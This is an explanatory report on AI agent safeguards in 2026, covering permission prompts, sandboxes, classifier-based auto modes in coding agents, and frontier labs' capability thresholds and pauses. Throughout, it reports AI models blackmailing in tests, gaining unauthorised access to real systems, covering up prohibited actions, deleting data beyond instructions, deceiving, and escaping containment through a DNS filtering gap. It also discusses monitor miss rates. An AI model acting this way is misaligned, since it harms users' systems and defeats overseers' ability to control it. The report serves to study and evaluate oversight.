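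Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A company that looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the two models were about equally safe, and might have given them the same autonomy.

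Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and in another the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. Even adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations helped slightly, although the model had no use for the tools. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they did most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models.

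OpenAI got a much less encouraging result from a similar idea. Its researchers trained one copy of their model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well, another on as many documents about systems that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then received the same reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but their average scores in realistic tests of agents were indistinguishable. In some tests, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour, which the researchers could not explain.

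The two results do not directly contradict each other. OpenAI used fictional scenarios and deliberately left out all later safety training, whereas Anthropic described a particular character in detail and reinforced it with examples. That combination may be what works. Still, the results mean we can't assume a model will behave well as an agent just because it has read many stories about AI systems that do.

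AI systems have also misbehaved outside fictional tests. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up prohibited actions. His team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, had moved towards more immediately useful work, partly to investigate such incidents and partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Without that written reasoning, it is harder to notice when a model behaves well only in familiar situations.

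In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, because a misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access. It also faults the models for motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had turned off the models' usual safeguards against hacking for these tests, so we can't infer from the incidents how often customers' agents would do the same. Still, the incidents show that a model can pass a test about blackmail and have other dangerous habits that alignment training did not remove.

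In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. *Returning to ARC* gives one reason to expect trouble later. Even people optimistic about training away or monitoring bad behaviour usually expect their methods to fail once humans can't recognise such behaviour when somebody points it out, and nobody knows when that will happen. RLHF is especially exposed to this problem, because a rater who can't tell which of two answers is better can't provide reliable data for training the reward model.

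## Permission prompts, sandboxes and automated checks in coding agents

Training can't guarantee that a model will behave well as an agent, so companies also put checks around it. Coding agents need these checks more than chatbots do, because they run commands on a programmer's computer, where a mistake can delete files or expose passwords. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first asked a person to approve nearly every action. By August 2026, a second AI model made most of those decisions by default. Anthropic presented each change as a gain in both safety and autonomy.

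| Stage | Date | What runs without a person's approval | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | From launch | Reading files and a few harmless commands | A person reads each request |
| Sandbox | October 2025 | Commands that stay within set limits | The operating system blocks other files and networks |
| Auto mode, as an option | March 2026 | Nearly everything | A second model blocks actions it judges dangerous |
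| Auto mode, as the default | August 2026 | Nearly everything, unless the user chooses otherwise | The same second model |

### A prompt for each action

Claude Code could originally read files freely but had to ask for approval before changing a file, running most commands or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that this could work because most users were developers, who could read a proposed command and judge its risk.

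The permission prompt meets the definition of a safety feature. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the dangers that the prompt and the later checks address. An agent may do more than the user wanted, misjudge what an action will affect, or follow hostile instructions planted in a web page or file (prompt injection). In one incident at the company, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) on a shared server. In another, it tried to change the structure of a live database.

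Within weeks of the launch, Anthropic noticed that the more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each, a problem it calls approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how developers make permission decisions, points out that web browsers have the same problem with security warnings. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

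A careful user would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% were dangerous, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they didn't approve everything. But they may have rejected those plans because they preferred another approach, not because they saw a danger.

Many users found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands automatically. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts off, although the option for this is called "dangerously skip permissions". Drivers had responded similarly to Tesla's steering-wheel check, touching the wheel just enough to silence the warnings.

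### The sandbox of October 2025

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. In Claude Code's version, the agent can change files only in the project's folder and connect only to servers the user allows. The operating system enforces these limits on the agent and any program it starts. Commands within these limits run without approval, and the user gets a prompt if the agent needs something outside them.

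Anthropic's announcement, *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), paired security with autonomy in its subtitle, "making Claude Code more secure and autonomous". In May 2026 Anthropic stated the reasoning more bluntly: "A tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight."

In internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. If the agent does the same amount of work, the average stretch between prompts becomes

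1 / (1 − 0.84) = 6.25

times as long. Anthropic also launched a version of Claude Code that runs on its own servers, each session in a separate sandbox. The developer Simon Willison, whom InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* (2025) quotes, described it as effectively a sandboxed copy of Claude Code with the permission checks skipped.

A sandbox is a strong safeguard because it limits the damage whatever the cause of the mistake and doesn't depend on a person staying alert, somewhat like the fences and platform doors of a driverless metro. However, it doesn't protect the files inside it, and it is inconvenient because much useful work needs the network or other parts of the computer, and each exception takes effort to set up. Many users who wanted long uninterrupted runs preferred to turn off the permission prompts rather than use a sandbox.

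### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, mainly for these users. In the launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic said the mode allowed "longer tasks with fewer interruptions" and carried less risk than skipping all permissions. Its engineers called it "a safer way to skip permissions".

Actions that only read files run without a check, as do edits inside the project, which the user can review and undo. A second model, the classifier, checks nearly everything else against the user's request and more than twenty rules, which cover things like destroying data, weakening security and interfering with other people's work. The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A separate check screens what the agent reads for planted instructions.

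If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person to approve actions.

The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If that check flags an action, a slower check reasons about it and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured how often the quick check alone and the two checks together were wrong, using 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond its instructions.

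| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

In 10,000 harmless actions, the second check therefore prevents about 810 needless blocks, but it also makes the system miss more than twice as many of the actions it is meant to stop. Anthropic chose this version over the stricter one, which interrupts users more often. That was reasonable if the stricter version would have driven users back to skipping permissions, but it still favoured autonomy. The miss rate was measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

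Anthropic acknowledged that, with a 17% miss rate, auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off the prompts but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved every action by hand.

### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

Less than five months later, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. It said the change was "enabling longer-running autonomous work, and catching more dangerous commands than manual review". Larger organisations later got the same default. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start in auto mode on every plan when used in a terminal or in VS Code, a popular code editor.

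The new default applied to people who had still been seeing prompts, so Anthropic needed to show that auto mode was at least as safe as manual approval. For the main test, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

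The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands both stopped, each stopped alone, and neither stopped.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked (137 of 937) but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). On the Victoria line, the protection system was valuable because it seldom failed at the same time as the driving system, but the testers tended to miss the same commands as auto mode, which made them a poor second line of defence.

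Approval fatigue explains part of the testers' result. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even at the start they missed about five out of six, so they would still have missed most of them if they had seen fewer prompts.

The study's main weakness is that its testers were paid to complete tasks in an artificial environment, where they may have assumed, correctly, that no command could do any damage. People guarding their own work would probably catch more than 13.6%, although they would have to do far better to match 89%. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas many of Claude's real mistakes depend on what the user meant by a vague request. Auto mode may do worse on those, as its 17% miss rate in March suggests. Anthropic, which published the study, also sells the product and benefits when people use it more.

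### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

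This evidence avoids the artificial setting, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often sessions of each kind get flagged. Suppose that the safety systems flag 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 in every 1,000 auto mode sessions. The number of sessions with serious harm per 1,000 would then be

manual approval: 10 × 6.3% = 0.63

auto mode: 30 × 2.4% = 0.72

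and auto mode would be slightly worse. These flagging rates are invented, and the real ones could just as well make auto mode look better.

People also choose their mode to suit the task, and some return to manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look more harmful than it is. The comparison is encouraging for auto mode, but it can't show that the same people doing the same work would have caused less than half as much harm in auto mode. Even then, total harm would fall only if agent use grew by a smaller factor than harm per session shrank.

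Anthropic describes three dangerous actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand parts of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Even one action of that size would be serious, and a person half-reading the permission prompt might have approved it. However, an agent that had been working under close supervision might never have proposed it.

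### Trust was growing before auto mode

Users had been giving Claude Code more freedom for some time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published a month before auto mode, found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions.

The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concluded that people had changed how they supervise, letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.

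That is a plausible reading, and simple complacency would not explain why interruptions rose. But users most often interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical information (32%), followed by Claude being slow or doing too much (17%). So the interruptions show that users cared about the result, but are weaker evidence that they would have noticed a dangerous command in time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the tool more from the start.

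The longest turns also got longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The length rose steadily and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and a better product contributed alongside more capable models. The sandbox appeared at the start of this period and may have helped, but the study did not measure its effect.

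Agents of all kinds, not just coding agents, seem to have been doing more. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, accounted for 27% of use in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. The other tools only read or analyse. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show how often agents used the tools or whether a person approved each action. Still, agents were getting more power to act before any of the automated checks became available.

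### What auto mode added

Claude has worked nine times longer between interruptions since the default changed, Vorwerck reports in *Running auto mode in production* (2026), an article on Anthropic's website. Business customers who adopted auto mode also produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than those who didn't. That comparison may overstate auto mode's effect, because teams that adopt a new tool early are often busier or more enthusiastic to begin with. More pull requests also don't necessarily make better software.

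Agents do some of the new work unsupervised. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. His team uses such agents to improve the software behind its vehicles. The agents study the cases that the software gets wrong, run experiments and try again, using test scores to measure progress. Zhou told Vorwerck, "Only auto mode enables this kind of workload."

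An agent with all permission prompts off could also work through the night, but Nuro's engineers could not use that option in practice, because the company's security and legal staff considered it too dangerous to approve. The company did allow auto mode, which is the best evidence that the feature led to autonomy that would not otherwise have existed there.

The effect may not have lasted long without Anthropic, though. Zhou had already started building a similar check, in which a small model approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person, but he dropped it when auto mode came out. Several people had the idea at about the same time, as happened with the miners' safety lamp.

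For everyone who had been answering prompts, the agent's autonomy rose sharply, because no person was checking each action any more. (On the scale of Feng, McDonald and Zhang, which accepts an AI system as the approver, its level need not have changed.)

### Who gained from the new default

A quarter of sessions began with all permission prompts off, so switching them to auto mode removes no approval check. It adds protection and slightly reduces the agent's autonomy, because the classifier can now block the agent. For these sessions, the safety argument for auto mode is very strong and doesn't depend on a study of paid testers.

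Introducing auto mode helped these users much more than making it the default did. Anthropic didn't change the settings of people who had pinned a different default, and it invited people who had chosen another mode to switch at most once. The users it switched automatically were mainly those who had never changed the setting and still saw prompts. An automatic check replaced their own review, so whether they became safer depends on how carefully they had been reading the prompts.

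If users were like the paid testers, they gained a great deal, but those who did read every command lost something. Anthropic still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, uses auto mode for most of his work but checks each action himself when a session touches live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck.

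Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval as it stood, when people might see a hundred prompts in a day, but it did not test every alternative. Another option would combine the sandbox with a classifier that allows routine actions and sends the few suspicious ones to a person. That person would see few prompts and have a reason to take each one seriously. Under auto mode, the agent instead has to look for another way, and a person usually gets involved only if that fails. This allows longer runs, but it isn't obviously safer.

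Anthropic's staff have at least accepted the same risk. They told Willison that "almost every single person" in the company uses auto mode. That suggests they trust it, but also means a weakness in the classifier would affect the company and its customers at the same time.

### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI took a similar path with its coding agent, Codex, which works in a sandbox by default and used to ask the user whenever it needed to do something outside it. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a separate agent answers these requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the sandbox, its limits and the rules for asking stay the same, and that "the difference is who reviews" the requests. This makes Auto-review an unusually clear example of replacing a human check.

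Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review allowed 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. In four of those seven cases Codex found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions instead of 3, or

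720 / 3 = 240

times as many. In general, Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review.

OpenAI's reasons closely match Anthropic's. Its users were also approving commands without understanding them, writing rules that were far too broad and switching to a mode with no enforced limits. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review "expands what Codex can do without human intervention". They hope agents will eventually earn the same permissions as employees.

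In tests with artificial cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 83% on real cases, because each company wrote its own test. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its aims.

Anthropic paid a company called Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, using the versions of both products current in July 2026. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without automatic review, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Anthropic models and 19.03% against OpenAI's.

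By these figures, automatic review helped OpenAI's model a lot, and Anthropic's models hardly needed it against these attacks. The test left out some safeguards that both companies build into their own browser tools, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. Another outside firm, Apollo Research, had more success against auto mode with attacks designed to find its weaknesses. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

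Cursor, which makes another popular coding tool, has adopted the same design. Its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations in this mode are interrupted at least once. At least three makers use automatic review, so a programmer who refused to use Claude Code would probably end up with a similar tool.

### Evidence from outside the companies

Independent research supports the companies' claim that people don't read permission prompts carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy were also more likely to approve actions this way when prompted.

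The survey relies on self-reports, and respondents may have been too generous to themselves. It also can't show whether autonomy makes people careless or careless people grant more autonomy. But the researchers weren't defending a change of default, and their results suggest that approval fatigue is more than an excuse for removing prompts.

There is less independent evidence on whether the automatic checks work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April, before Anthropic improved it, on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Such tasks can reveal weaknesses but not how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

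*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on harmless tasks, such as tidying up a folder, and found that products from several makers did things nobody had asked for. In one example, three of four agents deleted an old configuration file. Claude Code never overstepped when the task stated what the user had consented to, but it overstepped in 17.1% of cases when the researchers removed that statement. Real users seldom spell out what is off-limits, so tests that do can make agents look safer than they are. Clear instructions also appear to be a useful safeguard, and they don't require anyone to approve commands.

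The survey included 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. This is the survey's most worrying result, since Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes work by hand and these developers would seem to have the best reason to follow that advice.

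## Safeguards as a condition for running and releasing stronger models

The automatic checks on a coding agent apply to one action at a time. The companies that build the most capable models also have rules for deciding whether to train, use or release a model at all. Under these rules, a company may go ahead with a model above a certain level of capability only if it has specific safeguards in place. Companies adopted the rules to prevent catastrophes, but the rules also permit them to go ahead with such a model once the safeguards are in place.

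### Capability thresholds and safety cases

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company has said in advance it will need stronger safeguards. A typical example is the ability to help someone with modest resources make a biological weapon. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, an early description of good practice, recommends naming thresholds and safeguards beforehand and being prepared to pause if the safeguards aren't in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features companies' policies share.

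The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model, because a model that is good enough at hacking could do damage from inside the company.

The basic rule has four possible outcomes.

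| | Safeguards not ready | Safeguards ready |
|---|---|---|
| Model below the threshold | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Model above the threshold | Stop | Go ahead |

A company that has to stop can resume by building the safeguards, which is the purpose of the rule. But it can also decide that the model is below the threshold, or change the rule. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, senior management can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Laws in California and New York and a code of practice in the EU have begun to require such frameworks, but companies still make most of the judgements themselves.

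A company can explain why it thinks a model is safe enough in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that the new UN rules require for driverless cars. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using them in decisions about both developing and releasing models.

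A safety case might start from the claim that a model can't do harm over the internet during training, because it has no connection and monitoring would catch it if it found one. The developer would then need evidence for both points, such as the results of deliberate attempts to break out. If either point is wrong, the claim loses much of its support, as OpenAI discovered in September 2026.

### Claude Opus 4

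Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that passed certain thresholds had to move from ASL-2 safeguards to the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which were meant to prevent misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers someone would need to run a copy.

Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first model that Anthropic put under ASL-3. Anthropic applied this stricter protection as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model could substantially help people make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established this. Classifiers screened users' requests and Claude's answers and blocked dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success for the policy, because having to comply pushed the company to develop better classifiers and the burden on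 it was reasonable.

In this case the rule led Anthropic to add the safeguard, which then allowed it to release the model. It is hard to tell whether the rule also delayed the release, since Anthropic announced the model and its protection on the same day. According to Anthropic's list of its policies, version 2.2 of the rule took effect eight days before the release and narrowed the group of insiders whom ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing the weights. That change may have been sensible, because it is very hard to stop a determined employee who already has access. But a requirement constrains a company less if the company can change it shortly before a model has to meet it.

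The classifiers also had little to do with autonomy. They limited what people could learn about weapons, whereas one of Opus 4's selling points was that it could work on a task for hours, and it was among the models that resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests using fictional scenarios. The safeguard against weapons misuse therefore helped permit the release of a model that posed other dangers.

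### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's original policy said that the safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its safety procedures, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* recounts. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment.

One of Anthropic's reasons was that the thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

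Another reason was that Anthropic might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND wrote that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be involved by the time models became dangerous enough to need such safeguards, but governments had acted slowly.

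Anthropic also argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because if careful developers stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted a board member who contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

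The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic must publish nonbinding safety goals and grade its own progress toward them. It must also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review that report in some circumstances.

Many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of them now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Many expected Anthropic to keep making some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

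Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but it applied almost equally well in 2023, when the company hoped its example would lead to wider agreement on when to stop. Other companies adopted similar frameworks, but that agreement never came. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would put the company at a serious disadvantage, and Anthropic gave up the promise before it had to keep it. However, it did so openly, and says it could instead have defined the higher levels so loosely that they would have been easy to comply with. That would have kept the promise in name and made the change harder for outsiders to notice.

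Six weeks later, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, but did not release it to the public. It gave access to selected companies and organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software first. This counts against the prediction that safety would no longer interfere with business, although companies can also have commercial reasons for a small launch, such as a shortage of computers. It also shows that a company can hold back a model without a binding promise to do so.

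The simple rule leaves out the compromise of restricting access. The selected organisations could use the model, and restricting everyone else's access made that release acceptable.

### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and believed it had isolated, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by stopping its most capable models in research wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting that work resume.

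OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes further delays. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. Much of the work on Astra had to wait until staff moved it into more secure environments, starting with safety research.

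OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had not previously covered all training and use of models with tools. Detectors now examined a model's internal activity at every token and passed suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring required additional computing equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

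Monitoring can also restore a model's freedom, as another decision from July shows. After a model took unwanted actions during long internal tasks, OpenAI trained it to remember instructions better and added a monitor that, the company says, can pause a session and alert the user. The user then decides whether the model may continue, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model had explored other running machines and, without a good reason, tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. An outside reviewer might have rated this as more severe. OpenAI resumed using the model internally and justified this partly by the monitor.

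### The escape of 20 September

The stronger isolation failed again on 20 September. An agent practising searches in training was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to ask a public chatbot questions.

Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. But the job was not stopped for about two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* adds that the kill switch failed.

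OpenAI admitted that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It had also assumed, correctly, that monitoring would detect a successful attempt. But detection is of limited use if staff can't stop the model promptly. A good safety case would have needed evidence about the whole sequence, from the first suspicious action to the moment the model stopped.

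OpenAI stopped the affected training run and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. However, Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI decided to halt development hours after a disclosure on 25 September, so the broad pause may have lasted only about a week. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again.

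### The conditions for restarting

Before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and run more simulated attacks. It added blocks in two independent layers so that a single mistake could no longer let a model out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the wider arrangements. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through the barriers. Monitoring alerts security staff and automatically stops the job if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

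OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system stops the output in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the system itself fails, the models stop too.

The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. If monitoring again needed the full 15 minutes and the automatic halt then worked as intended, the job would stop after

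15 minutes + 35 seconds ≈ 16 minutes

instead of about two and a half hours. That is a large improvement, though a fast model could still do a lot in 16 minutes.

On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. A developer may therefore have to argue that training is safe before the resulting model exists.

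OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage of use to the next.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers | A closed environment without live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, in everyday work | The internet, internal messages, OpenAI's source code and systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
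| External deployment | Customers and the public | Users' own systems and data | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI reviews a model before deploying it internally. The review can block the model, but passing it gives the model much more power to act, and OpenAI calls internal deployment a large change in risk. Before a model leaves isolation, staff test whether it evades restrictions and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of real coding work. Employees who use the model in Codex must normally also use Auto-review, which automatically checks agents' actions.

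Isolation still matters a great deal because research can involve more autonomy than any public product. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents it set to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. When it releases models publicly, OpenAI reserves some capabilities for vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos. OpenAI's Daybreak programme serves people who defend computer systems, and Rosalind is for life sciences research.

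### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On the day it published its ideas on safety cases, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had problems with deception and with staying within the limits of authorised tasks.

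OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and had designed it to do more complex work without human help, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. A safety requirement therefore directly prevented an increase in autonomy. The problem lay in the model's own behaviour, so OpenAI could not solve it just by adding stronger external controls.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers waiting for GPT-6.1 got a newer model at most about two months later than planned. If OpenAI had corrected the faults in the meantime, the safety requirement worked as intended. If the newer model had similar faults and passed because OpenAI had changed the tests or added a monitor, the requirement restrained the company much less. The best way to tell would be to run the same tests on both models and publish the results.

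### Whether safeguards slow development or justify it

OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, and the shelved model, the paused training and the cost of monitoring all support this. The company called off a launch a few weeks beforehand, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted safeguards only as an excuse to continue.

But new safeguards were also the usual reason OpenAI started again. Better monitoring helped return the misbehaving model to employees, stronger isolation let research resume after the Hugging Face incident, and a repaired network filter and more testing ended the September pause. People who distrust the companies can reasonably say that such rules make a stop temporary by design, because they specify what a company must build to continue.

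The disagreement depends partly on what the safeguards are compared with. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training powerful models with weaker isolation and incomplete monitoring. Compared with that, the new safeguards slowed OpenAI down and probably made training safer. After two escapes, however, OpenAI would have struggled to defend carrying on as before, to its own staff or to anyone else. Compared with staying paused, the same safeguards made more training possible, and a measure that first restrains training can later be used to justify it.

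The most helpful evidence would show what companies would have done without a safeguard. Internal records could show whether managers refused to run a model until a particular monitor was ready, or decided to run it first and added the monitor afterwards. It would also help to know how many reviews ended in refusal, how long the delays lasted, and whether anyone changed the criteria after seeing the results. OpenAI publishes some test results when it releases a model and has outsiders test its most capable ones, but that reveals little about models it never releases.

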